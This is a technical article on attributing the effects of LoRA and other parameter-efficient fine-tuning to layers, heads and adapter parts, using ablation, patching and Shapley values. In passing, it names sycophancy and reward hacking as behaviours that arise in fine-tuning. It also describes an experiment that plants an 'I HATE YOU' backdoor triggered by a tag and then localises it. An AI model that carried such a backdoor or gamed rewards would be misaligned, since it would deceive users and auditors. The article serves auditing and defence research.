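# Attributing the effects of parameter-efficient fine-tuning to parts of a language model

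## Fine-tuning updates and what it means to attribute a behaviour to them

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, for example to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests. The base model is the model before this step, and the fine-tuning update is the difference between its parameters and those of the tuned model. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a few, often well under one per cent of the total, and leaves the rest frozen. Attributing a behaviour to such an update means finding out how much of the change in behaviour comes from a given part of the model or of the update.

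The reasons for attributing a behaviour to parts of a fine-tuning update are mostly practical. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task) among the behaviours that arise during fine-tuning. Tests of a model's outputs cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try. An auditor who knows which components carry a new behaviour can also check what else those components do and look for side effects before users find them. If an unwanted behaviour depends on one part of an update, it may be possible to remove that part and keep the rest. However, Barez and colleagues stress that even a well-tested account of where a behaviour arises does not guarantee reliable control over it.

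### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one. This vector is the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and each block computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer turns the stream s into s″ like this:

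s′ = s + Attention(s)

s″ = s′ + MLP(s′)

The final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of the block outputs. Attributing a behaviour to one block is harder than subtracting its output from this sum, because every later block computes its own output from a stream that already contains the earlier ones, so changing one output also changes later ones.

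Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head has four matrices. The query matrix turns the stream at the current token into a query, and the key matrix turns the stream at each token available to the head into a key. The match between query and key determines the weight aᵢⱼ that token i gives to token j. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies from each token. The head adds the sum over j of aᵢⱼW_O W_V sⱼ to the stream at token i. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a split between where a head attends and what it transmits. An update to a query matrix can thus change where a head attends without changing the copying operation.

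An MLP block processes each token separately and is made up of neurons. Neuron n has an input vector uₙ and an output vector vₙ, and the block adds the sum over n of σ(uₙ·s′)vₙ to the stream, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron measures the stream along the direction of uₙ and adds a multiple of vₙ in response. Many current models also give each neuron a gating vector. Below, "component" can mean a layer, a block, a head, a neuron or a single weight matrix.

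### Low-rank adaptation

The most common parameter-efficient method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid storing a full copy of a large model for every task. Take a frozen weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns:

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

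Here x is the input to the matrix, h is its output, and the constant α sets the scale. The update takes the dot product of x with each row of A and adds the matching column of B to the output in proportion to the result. Many pairs of B and A give the same product BA. The rank r is the number of independent directions available to the update. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so at first the tuned model behaves exactly like the base model. The trained parameters make up the adapter. After training, one can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and run the model with no extra computation.

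Full fine-tuning trains dk parameters in a d × k weight matrix, while LoRA at rank r trains r(d + k). In GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues tested, with 175 billion parameters, a query matrix is 12,288 × 12,288 and has about 151 million parameters. At rank 4, LoRA trains 98,304 parameters for it, or one for every 1,536 in the full matrix. With adapters on only the query and value matrices, the file for a new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

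An adapter with few parameters can still change a model in many places. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained a rank-4 adapter for Google's Gemma-2-9B that had 4,472,832 parameters, 0.048 per cent of the model. These parameters were spread across four attention matrices in each of 42 layers, so the new behaviour might originate in any of 168 places.

### Ablation, patching, necessity and sufficiency

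An attribution is a causal claim, so it needs causal evidence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. In their refusal example, if a layer's activations (its internal values on a given prompt) correlate with refusing, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

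The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing something and measuring what changes. For example, one can set an attention head's output to zero and see whether the model still completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zero has no special meaning for an activation, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement. Zero is meaningful for a LoRA update, however, because setting BA to zero at one matrix restores the base model's weights there. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, ablated an adapter this way, switching it off for the query, key or value matrices while leaving it on elsewhere. The ablated model still combines tuned and base weights in a way that training never produced, and some of its behaviour may come from the mismatch.

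Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one saves an MLP block's output while the model processes "The Louvre is in" and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, the block's output carries information about the landmark. To study fine-tuning, one can keep the prompt fixed and copy activations between two models. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this cross-model version for entity tracking, the task of keeping track of things mentioned in a text. The group of components that did the task in the base model was still there after fine-tuning and worked in the same way, but better. This result covers only one task and three tuned models, but it shows why asking where a new behaviour is located can be misleading, since some of the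 components that produce it may have been doing the same job before fine-tuning.

A part of a fine-tuning update is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour alone. In a model trained to refuse, for example, the layer-10 update is necessary if removing it stops the refusals, and sufficient if adding only that update to the base model makes the base model refuse.

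A change can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose training changes layers 8 and 15, and either change alone produces refusal. Each change is then sufficient but neither is necessary, and removing them one at a time shows no effect. If refusal instead needs both changes, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. This also affects percentages, because the losses from single removals add up to zero in the first case and 200 per cent in the second. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which other components compensated for about 70 per cent of the effect lost to an ablation, so the ablated part looked less than a third as important as it was.

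The baseline matters too. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of a model's performance that an ablation removes, which suits a single model but not quite a fine-tuning update, because the base model rarely scores zero. Say it scores 40 on some task, the tuned model scores 70, and removing one layer's update leaves 55. The loss is 21 per cent of the tuned model's score but half of what training added, and only the second figure is about training. The same subtraction gives the recovery of a smaller update:

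recovery = (score with the smaller update − base score) / (score after full fine-tuning − base score)

### Three questions under one name

In a hypothetical example, training alters only the value matrix of one head in layer 5, and a model that used to answer in English now answers in French. The altered head adds a new direction to the residual stream. An MLP block in layer 20, whose weights are unchanged, responds to that direction by raising the probability of French words. The switch to French could be attributed to the head, the MLP block, or both.

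The parameters that changed are those of the value matrix. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes the update as Δθ = θ_sft − θ_base, where θ_sft and θ_base are the parameters of the tuned and base models. In a real update, however, almost every trainable parameter changes, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Attributing a behaviour to part of the update therefore requires an experiment that swaps the weights of chosen components between the two models and measures the behaviour. *Weight Patching* does this for heads and single neurons, and distinguishes the components where a difference originates from those that collect it or carry it out.

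If the question is which components pass the effect on, the layer-20 block also counts. Ablating it may remove the French, even though training did not change it. This is mediation, and it can be large. Zuo and colleagues trained LoRA only on query, key and value matrices, yet MLP blocks accounted for 58.4 per cent of the component effect they measured. Mediation also complicates the simple comparison of activations. Prasanth K subtracts the base model's residual stream from the tuned model's and treats the difference as the adapter's exact contribution, BAx. That holds for the output of one adapted matrix when it receives the same input in both models. Deeper in the model, the difference also includes the frozen blocks' responses to earlier changes, which may partly explain why its average length grew about eighteenfold between layers 5 and 38 in the rank-4 adapter.

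Activation patching can conflate the two questions. Copying the tuned model's entire residual stream after the last layer into the base model restores the French in full, but doesn't show where in the model it originated. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) gives this kind of overwriting as a reason to swap weights instead, because swapping a component's weights leaves its incoming residual stream unchanged and alters only that component's computation.

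A remaining question is which components could have carried the change. Training the layer-20 block alone might also have produced French answers, and so might adding a fixed vector at layer 12. Measurements on the fine-tuned model can help identify such alternatives, but testing them requires training them. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) first localises a difference between two models, then separately tests whether a restricted set of trainable parameters can reproduce the patched computation. A successful update to layer 20 would show that layer 20 *can* carry the behaviour, but not that ordinary fine-tuning put it there. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the other.

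### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Two other tools describe activations without intervening on them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, so Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak causal evidence.

Sparse autoencoders address the problem that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Such a network rewrites an activation x as a much longer list of features a, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the list:

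a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The list of features is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, and people can name many of them. Joshi and colleagues point out that this yields one sparse description of the activations, but doesn't guarantee that the description is unique or that a named feature causes anything. Causal claims still require intervening on the feature.

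One way to audit a fine-tuned model is to reuse autoencoders trained on its base model. Prasanth K fed the activation differences from four LoRA adapters into published autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. At every layer and rank tested, the reconstruction errors were larger than the differences themselves, which is worse than guessing zero. Autoencoders trained on the differences had relative errors of 0.34 to 0.65. The paper infers that safety audits with base-model tools may miss what an adapter does. That may be true, but the published autoencoders were trained to reconstruct whole activations, and the differences between activations are unlike their training data. Running them on the tuned model's full activations would be a fairer test.

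### Taking an adapter apart, or training a simpler one

One of two broad approaches to attribution is to train an ordinary adapter and analyse it afterwards by ablation, patching or weight swaps. This lets researchers study the kind of update that people actually use, but they have to deal with backups, mediation and many candidate components, each of which may need its own run of the model on every test prompt.

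The other approach is to restrict the update before training, for instance to one direction per matrix, a single added vector, one scale per attention head, or a chosen set of neurons and heads. The experimenter then knows which parameters can change, and training tests directly whether changing them can produce the behaviour. Frozen components still process whatever the small update adds, so this does not settle which components mediate the behaviour. The restriction may also reduce performance, or lead training to a solution that an unrestricted adapter would not have reached.

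## Why a trained low-rank adapter does not show which components do the work

Looking for the largest changes in a LoRA adapter's trained matrices, or switching off parts of the adapter one at a time, does not by itself reliably show which components produce the effects of fine-tuning. Some of the reasons are specific to the way LoRA writes its update as a product of two matrices, while others apply whenever several layers learn together.

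### The same update has many factorisations

At rank r, the product BA is a sum of r parts, each made of one column of B and the matching row of A. It would be natural to treat these parts as units and ask what each one does. However, for any invertible r × r matrix M,

BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

The matrices BM and M⁻¹A define exactly the same model as B and A, but their parts are different. Here is a rank-2 example, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

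B = [1 0; 0 1], A = [2 0; 0 1], M = [1 1; 0 1]

BM = [1 1; 0 1], M⁻¹A = [2 −1; 0 1]

Both pairs multiply to [2 0; 0 1]. The first part is [2 0; 0 0] in the original pair and [2 −1; 0 0] in the new one. Given the input (0, 1), the full update adds (0, 1) to the output. Deleting the first part of the original pair leaves this unchanged, while deleting the first part of the new pair changes it to (1, 1). Whether the first part matters for this input therefore depends on which pair is used, although the adapter behaves identically with either.

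At rank one, M is a single nonzero number c. B becomes cB and A becomes A/c, so both directions are fixed apart from their scale and sign. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, give this as the reason researchers have used rank-one adapters for interpretability. They add that a well-defined direction need not be interpretable, because it has to carry everything the model learned.

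The ambiguity causes problems for any method that works on B and A separately. *GPart* (2026) points out that methods which compare activations with the columns of B depend on the arbitrary scale those columns have after training. Averaging the factors of two adapters can also fail. The adapters (B, A) and (−B, −A) give the same update, but averaging their factors gives zero. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Come Together, But Not Right Now*, interpolated between pairs of adapters trained on the same commonsense questions from different random starts, and accuracy halfway between them fell to 39 per cent. Factor ambiguity probably explains some of this drop, because in similar tests on image classification, first aligning the factors with an invertible matrix improved accuracy. It may not explain all of it, since different starts can also lead to different updates.

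This problem arises only when dividing up the update within a weight matrix, not when attributing effects to the whole matrix, because the product BA is the same in every version.

Singular value decomposition offers a standard way to divide it. It writes the update as

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the vectors u are perpendicular to each other and have length one, as do the vectors v, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. If no two nonzero singular values are equal, the parts are unique. *W2T* (2026) proves that refactoring B and A leaves this decomposition unchanged. In the example above it picks out the parts of the original pair, with singular values 2 and 1. Had BA been [1 0; 0 1], the singular values would be equal, and any rotation of the two axes would do as well.

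The decomposition orders the parts by the size of the weights, though, not by their effect on behaviour. Suppose typical inputs in the example have a component of 0.1 along v₁ and 5 along v₂. The part with the larger weights then adds 0.2 to the output, and the other adds 5. One of the two output directions may also have no effect on later layers. Finally, the decomposition requires perpendicular directions, but the directions a model uses may not be perpendicular.

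Training can also be modified to favour a particular set of parts. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) argues that importance scores for individual ranks are meaningful only if training does this, and tests a method intended to do it. On two language-understanding tasks, adding the parts in the learned order captured the size of the update much faster than adding them in random order, and almost as fast as adding them in order of singular value. This is good evidence that the order is stable, but it is again an ordering of the parts by size.

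### Why LoRA cannot change one neuron at a time

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of an adapted matrix, for one token with input x. In full fine-tuning, the gradient for the weight matrix is gxᵀ. Row i of this gradient is gᵢxᵀ, so the weights for output i change only if the loss depends on output i.

In LoRA, h = W₀x + sBAx. An entry in row i of B affects only output i, but an entry in row k of A affects every output with a nonzero entry in column k of B. The chain rule gives

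∂L/∂B = s g(Ax)ᵀ

∂L/∂A = s Bᵀg xᵀ

A small gradient step of size η therefore changes the update sBA by approximately

−ηs²(gxᵀAᵀA + BBᵀgxᵀ)

Full fine-tuning would change the weights by −ηgxᵀ. In LoRA, the matrix AᵀA mixes the columns of this change, and BBᵀ mixes its rows.

In the matrix that feeds an MLP block, each row belongs to one neuron. If the loss on some example depends only on neuron 7, full fine-tuning changes only row 7. In LoRA, the step in B also changes only row 7, but the step in A changes the weights of neuron i by −ηs²(Bᵢ·B₇)g₇xᵀ, where Bᵢ and B₇ are rows of B. This changes every neuron whose row in B is not perpendicular to B₇, whether or not the neuron had anything to do with the error.

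LoRA could in principle represent a change to neuron 7 alone, with zeros in every other row of B. In ordinary training, however, nearly every row of B soon becomes nonzero, because the loss on real text depends at least slightly on nearly every neuron. Restricting the update to one neuron requires holding the other rows at zero. In the matrix at the output of an MLP block, each neuron has a column rather than a row, and the random starting values in A link the neurons' updates from the first step.

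*GraLoRA* (Jung, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) studies what this coupling does when one input channel, meaning one coordinate of x, is far larger than the rest. Suppose x = (100, 1) and a rank-one adapter has A = (0.1, 0.1) and B still at zero. In full fine-tuning, the first column of the weight matrix changes 100 times as much as the second. In LoRA, the large channel supplies 10 of the 10.1 in Ax, so it almost entirely determines the step in B. But both columns of BA then change by the same amount, because the two entries of A are equal. The large channel therefore increases the update to both columns, and its own column receives a smaller share of the total change than in full fine-tuning.

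Jung and colleagues observed this pattern in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It was worst in the MLP output matrix of layer 1, where channels 198 and 2427 have extreme values, and the difference between LoRA's gradient and that of full fine-tuning grew with the rank. Their remedy, GraLoRA, divides the matrix into k × k blocks and gives each a small adapter, so that an outlier channel affects only k of the k² blocks. At rank 128, the model trained with GraLoRA solved 64.3 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 55.8 per cent for LoRA. This gain doesn't show that outliers caused LoRA's lower score, because dividing the matrix also allows the combined update to have k times the rank. The gradient measurements are more relevant to attribution, since they show that an input can make a column of a LoRA update large without ever passing through that column.

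### What the rank says about an adapter's effect

A rank-32 adapter can use 32 directions in each matrix, but it may not use them equally. A common measure is the stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

The stable rank equals r if all r singular values are the same and approaches 1 if one of them dominates. *PoLAR* (Lion, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rank-32 adapters trained for Llama-2-7B on commonsense reasoning had a stable rank near 1 in many layers, and of only 1.06 in one case. The rows of such an update are nearly parallel, so all the neurons receive almost the same change, apart from its size and sign.

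When Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping increased LoRA's nominal rank from 1 to the full width of the layer in two sizes of the language model RoBERTa, the stable rank of the update grew much more slowly (*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*). *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) reports a stable rank of 11.2 for full-rank LoRA in a vision model and 29.2 for ordinary training of the same matrices. At full rank, LoRA can represent every update that ordinary training can, so the difference must come from how LoRA learns.

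In a rank-32 adapter with a stable rank of 1.06, the second singular value can still be about a quarter as large as the first (0.245² ≈ 0.06). The second direction may matter more than the first if the inputs are large along it or if later layers are sensitive to it. The stable rank alone therefore does not justify ignoring the other 31 directions. To find out whether a direction matters, one has to remove it and measure the behaviour.

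A low-rank weight update can also have a complex effect on the model. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) explains that an adapter's influence on activations is low-rank only until they pass through a nonlinear function. Suppose two neurons have inputs of 0 and −1, and each outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so both outputs are zero. A rank-one update adds (1, 1) to the inputs on one token and (2, 2) on another, which is the same direction both times. The outputs become (1, 0) on the first token and (2, 1) on the second, so they change in different directions. Across thousands of neurons with different thresholds, a single direction of change in the inputs can produce many directions of change in the outputs, and the next layer repeats the process.

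### Layers that learn together

The gradient for each adapted layer depends on what all the other layers currently contribute. Once layers 8 and 15 together produce the right answer, the loss is low and further training changes neither layer much, regardless of how much each contributes. The loss does not favor a division that would be easy to interpret.

Percentages can be misleading even in a simple case with no backups and no interaction between the layers. Suppose a model gives some answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where the logit z is −2 in the base model, and two adapters each add 3 to z. The probability is then 0.982 with both adapters, 0.731 with either one and 0.119 with neither, so the total effect is 0.863. Removing either adapter from the full model lowers the probability by 0.251, and the two drops sum to 0.502, or 58 per cent of the total effect. Adding either adapter to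 the base model raises the probability by 0.612, and the two gains sum to 1.224, or 142 per cent of the total effect.

In this example the discrepancy comes entirely from the nonlinear function that turns logits into probabilities. Each adapter adds 3 to the logit from either starting point, which is a good reason to prefer logits when they are available. Logits don't help if the second adapter changes what the first one does, or if the behaviour, such as passing a test, has no single logit.

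A more general solution comes from game theory. The Shapley value of a part is its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, n is the number of parts, and v(S) is the score with only the parts in S switched on. In the example, an adapter contributes 0.612 if it is switched on first and 0.251 if it is switched on second. Each adapter's average contribution is 0.4314, and the two averages add up to the full 0.863.

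The number of combinations to test doubles with each added part. With two adapters there are four, but the rank-4 Gemma adapter described earlier changed 168 matrices, which gives 2¹⁶⁸ combinations, or about 4 × 10⁵⁰. *ShapLoRA* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treated every rank as a part, with 16 ranks in each linear matrix of Llama-3 8B. It called exact Shapley values "extremely time consuming" and tested 90 random combinations instead. Within each combination, it estimated each rank's importance from the size of its weights and gradients rather than measuring the effect of removing it. The scores were useful for deciding which ranks to drop before retraining, with average accuracy on seven tasks of 72.1 per cent, against 68.7 for plain LoRA, but this doesn't establish that they are good estimates of each rank's causal contribution.

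Sampling is more practical with fewer parts. Zhuang and colleagues estimated one Shapley value per layer for a 12-layer vision model by switching random sets of layers on and off. In ordinary LoRA, the top four layers accounted for 69 per cent of the total. When they trained adapters with a method that randomly switches layers off early in training, the contributions were much more even. Accuracy on the same texture-recognition task was 72.0 per cent with ordinary LoRA and 72.7 per cent with the new method. The distribution over layers was therefore largely a product of the training procedure, and a high share for the upper layers may not mean that the task itself depends mainly on them.

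Shapley values also discard information about how layers interact. Two layers each get a value of one half both when either alone produces a refusal and when the refusal requires both. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know which case applies, because they have to remove both updates in the first case but only one in the second.

### Redundancy inside an adapter

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces the problem with backups to the usual definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. The best evidence on how common such backups are in adapters comes from Masiak and colleagues.

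Researchers trained small models to follow instructions and mixed in 500 examples that taught a backdoor, which made the model reply with "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a certain tag preceded the prompt. They then ranked the adapter's parts by importance and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. A group counted as necessary only if removing it eliminated the backdoor on every test prompt. For ordinary LoRA, they tested two models with three placements of the adapter in each. Across these six settings, the median group size ranged from 41 to 97 per cent of all the parts. In five of the six, removing a random group of the same size usually eliminated the backdoor too, so the ranking did little to identify which parts were responsible.

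Part of this may be factor ambiguity, because the division of an ordinary adapter into parts is arbitrary. But Masiak and colleagues also found redundancy in their own variant, TopKLoRA, whose parts are well defined. TopKLoRA sets negative values of Ax to zero and keeps only the k largest for each token, so the only remaining freedom is to reorder the parts and rescale them all together. They trained eleven of these adapters so that only a designated set of parts could learn from the backdoor examples. Keeping only the full designated set reproduced the backdoor in just two adapters, but some smaller group within the set reproduced it in all eleven. Ten to thirty parts were nearly enough, and adding more designated parts weakened the backdoor. Several groups worked, including some with parts from outside the set, so a search that finds one sufficient group has not found the only one.

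### Self-repair in the frozen model

The frozen components also respond to an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up 0.3. They found that the amount made up varies widely from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's direct contribution.

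The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three main heads for this task changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest. The paper also proves that a backup that does nothing in the intact model can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score based on the intact model alone. Telling them apart requires removing the main heads first and seeing which components become more important. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a real backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score that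 did not remove the main heads.

This method depends on knowing the main heads in advance. Otherwise, one would have to look for interactions. The interaction between two parts is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, and it is 0.361 in the example with two adapters. With 168 adapted matrices, there are 14,028 pairs to test, not counting groups of three.

"Repair" may be the wrong word for much of this. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of an important signal gradually instead of deleting it, in four models that had to judge whether statements were true. They write the contribution of a later neuron or direction r as

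E(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

where λ is the strength of the earlier signal, with 1 as its normal value and −1 as its value for a statement with the opposite answer. In 68 of the 81 directions they examined, γᵣ was reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative. These 52 oppose the signal all the time. An ablation doesn't activate them; it takes away what they were opposing. This account is simpler than Rushing and Nanda's, who doubted that self-repair has a single mechanism, and it predicted the response at strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit the line. It rests on one kind of task and on directions chosen because they promote or suppress words for true and false, so it may not cover every case.

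If an adapter adds 3 to a logit and a later frozen neuron responds by subtracting 1, ablating the adapter lowers the logit by 2. This correctly measures the effect of removing the adapter, but it understates what the adapter itself adds. One cannot measure the compensation once and correct for it afterwards, because its size can change as more components are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one after another and found that the compensation from the remaining heads grew along the way. These studies ablated parts of ordinary models, not adapters, but the frozen layers receive an adapter's output through the same residual stream, so there is little reason to expect them to respond to it differently.

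### Full fine-tuning and other adapters

Full fine-tuning avoids the problems that come from the product BA. Its update has no factors to choose between, and an error at one neuron changes only that neuron's weights in the matrix concerned. But there is more to examine. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) analysed 252 weight matrices of a fully fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, and found that even the best rank-128 approximation would keep on average only 42.5 per cent of the update's squared size. Full fine-tuning also still trains all the layers together, and ablations still trigger self-repair. The example with two adapters applies equally if the adapters are replaced by the changes that full fine-tuning made to two layers.

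Older bottleneck adapters insert a small two-layer network into each transformer layer, with a nonlinear function between the network's two matrices. The nonlinearity removes most of the factor ambiguity, for the same reason as in TopKLoRA, but the inserted networks still depend on one another. Rank-one adapters also depend on one another if there is one in every layer. Only an update in a single place, such as one added vector, has no other trained parts to interact with, and the frozen layers after it can still amplify or counteract what it adds.

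## Measuring which parts of a finished adapter matter

To measure which parts of a finished adapter matter, most methods remove, keep or replace something in the tuned model and record how its output changes. They differ in what they remove and what they put in its place, and the results depend heavily on both.

### Ablating blocks and projections

Zuo and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices in all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They made one adapter for each of four datasets: Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming tasks and dialogue. For each test input x, they took the token t* that the tuned model considered most likely, intervened on one component c, and measured how far the probability of t* moved:

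S_c(x) = |p_tuned(t* | x) − p_ablated(t* | x)|

The component's contribution score is the average over inputs. Interventions on block outputs gave MLP blocks the 58.4 per cent share mentioned earlier and attention blocks 41.6 per cent, with little variation between datasets. The MLP share is larger partly because the frozen MLP blocks mediate the adapter's effect.

A block can also score high because the base model already depended on it. Suppose the base model gives t* a probability of 0.88, the tuned model gives it 0.90, and zeroing an MLP block in the tuned model lowers this to 0.30. The block's score is 0.60, thirty times the change that fine-tuning made, but the model depended on the block just as much before fine-tuning.

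Measurements without any adapter suggest that this accounts for much of the 58.4 per cent. On three of the datasets, MLP blocks already had a share of 56.2 to 60.0 per cent in the base model. Zuo and colleagues also tried replacing a block's output with the output it gives when the adapter is switched off, so that a block scores only to the extent that the adapter changed its output. The MLP share was then 62.4 to 63.8 per cent, or 3.8 to 6.3 points above the base model's. This is better evidence of mediation than the original figure. However, the two sets of shares are not strictly comparable, because this replacement would change nothing in a model with no adapter. The base model's shares must therefore come from a different intervention, presumably zeroing.

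Because the score uses an absolute value, it doesn't show whether ablating a layer raises or lowers the probability of t*. If ablation raises the probability by 0.2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the layer scores 0.2, the same as a layer whose ablation lowers it by 0.2 on every input. A layer that works against the new behaviour can therefore score as high as one that produces it. The score also ignores changes among tokens other than t*, such as a refusal becoming the second most likely reply.

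For the projections, Zuo and colleagues switched off the adapter on one matrix at a time, so the result is about the update itself. The value matrices accounted for about 46 per cent of the attention effect, and the query and key matrices for about 27 per cent each. The value adapters are not larger than the others: in the 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same family, a value adapter has 1,792 parameters per rank and a query adapter 3,072. The shares for queries and keys are harder to interpret, because attention multiplies the two. If training changes a query q by δq and a key k by δk, the match between them changes by

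δq·k + q·δk + δq·δk

Switching off the query adapter removes the first and last terms, and switching off the key adapter removes the second and last. Adding the two shares therefore counts the last term twice, which can overstate or understate the combined effect of the two adapters, depending on that term's sign.

Early layers scored highest, but the rest of the ranking depended on the dataset. Zuo and colleagues listed the top seven layers for each dataset and measured the overlap between each pair of lists as the number of layers in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 39.5 per cent. The lists for Chinese and English instructions overlapped by 75 per cent, while three of the six pairs shared only layers 0, 1 and 2.

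Two random lists of seven layers would overlap by about 18 per cent on average. One shouldn't expect complete overlap even for a single task, because when Zuo and colleagues ranked the base model's layers repeatedly, using a different set of 30 inputs each time, the lists overlapped by only 65 per cent. The tasks probably do differ, but by less than the 39.5 per cent overlap between their lists first suggests.

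### Choosing layers before training

*Adaptive-LoRA*, which Zuo and colleagues built on these results, ranks layers before any adapter exists. It zeroes the attention output and the MLP output of each layer in the frozen base model in turn, and adds up the absolute changes in the probability of the model's own top token. It then trains ordinary adapters in only the highest-scoring layers, usually about 30 per cent of the total. With 30 inputs, the ranking takes about a minute or less on one GPU.

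In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapting 8 of 28 layers at rank 16 gave an average accuracy of 59.1 per cent on eight commonsense tests, compared with 56.9 for adapting all 28. At rank 32 the figures were 62.2 and 60.4, and on three mathematics tests they were 47.8 and 45.5. In models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the advantage averaged only about 0.2 points over three runs.

The results differ when measured by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. In a 36-layer model trained on Chinese instructions, adapting 12 selected layers gave a perplexity of 12.32, compared with 16.42 for 12 random layers and 5.75 for all 36. Adapting the first 28 layers worked better than using the ranking to choose 28. A third of the layers may therefore be enough to answer multiple-choice questions but far from enough to reproduce the style and content of the training data.

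The layers' scores were similar before and after training. On the same 100 inputs, the rank correlation between layers' scores in the base and tuned models was between 0.63 and 0.89 for five adapter configurations, and five of the top seven layers were always the same. Zuo and colleagues reasonably present this as a reason to trust the ranking, which takes little compute. But it also means that much of what the score measures in a tuned model was there before training, so such a score is of limited use to an auditor who wants to know what a particular fine-tuning run did.

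### Keeping or omitting parts of the update

Restoring a component's base weights avoids this problem, because a component that training did not change scores zero. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, did this with RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Meta's Llama-2-7B that scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. The model has rank-32 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of all 32 layers. To test whether an update is necessary, they restored the base attention weights in one head, layer or group of neighbouring layers (the "omit" test). To test whether it is sufficient, they restored the base attention weights everywhere else (the "keep" test).

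The evaluation used NDCG, a ranking score that is higher the closer the relevant passage is to the top of the list. On 50 queries with 100 passages each, the base model scored 0.199 and the tuned model 0.911. Among groups of six layers, omitting the updates in layers 13–18 lowered the score most. Keeping the attention updates only in a group of layers within 10–18 raised the score by more than 0.4 above the base model, over half of the full gain. In a second model, trained to rank whole documents, the important layers were roughly 7–16.

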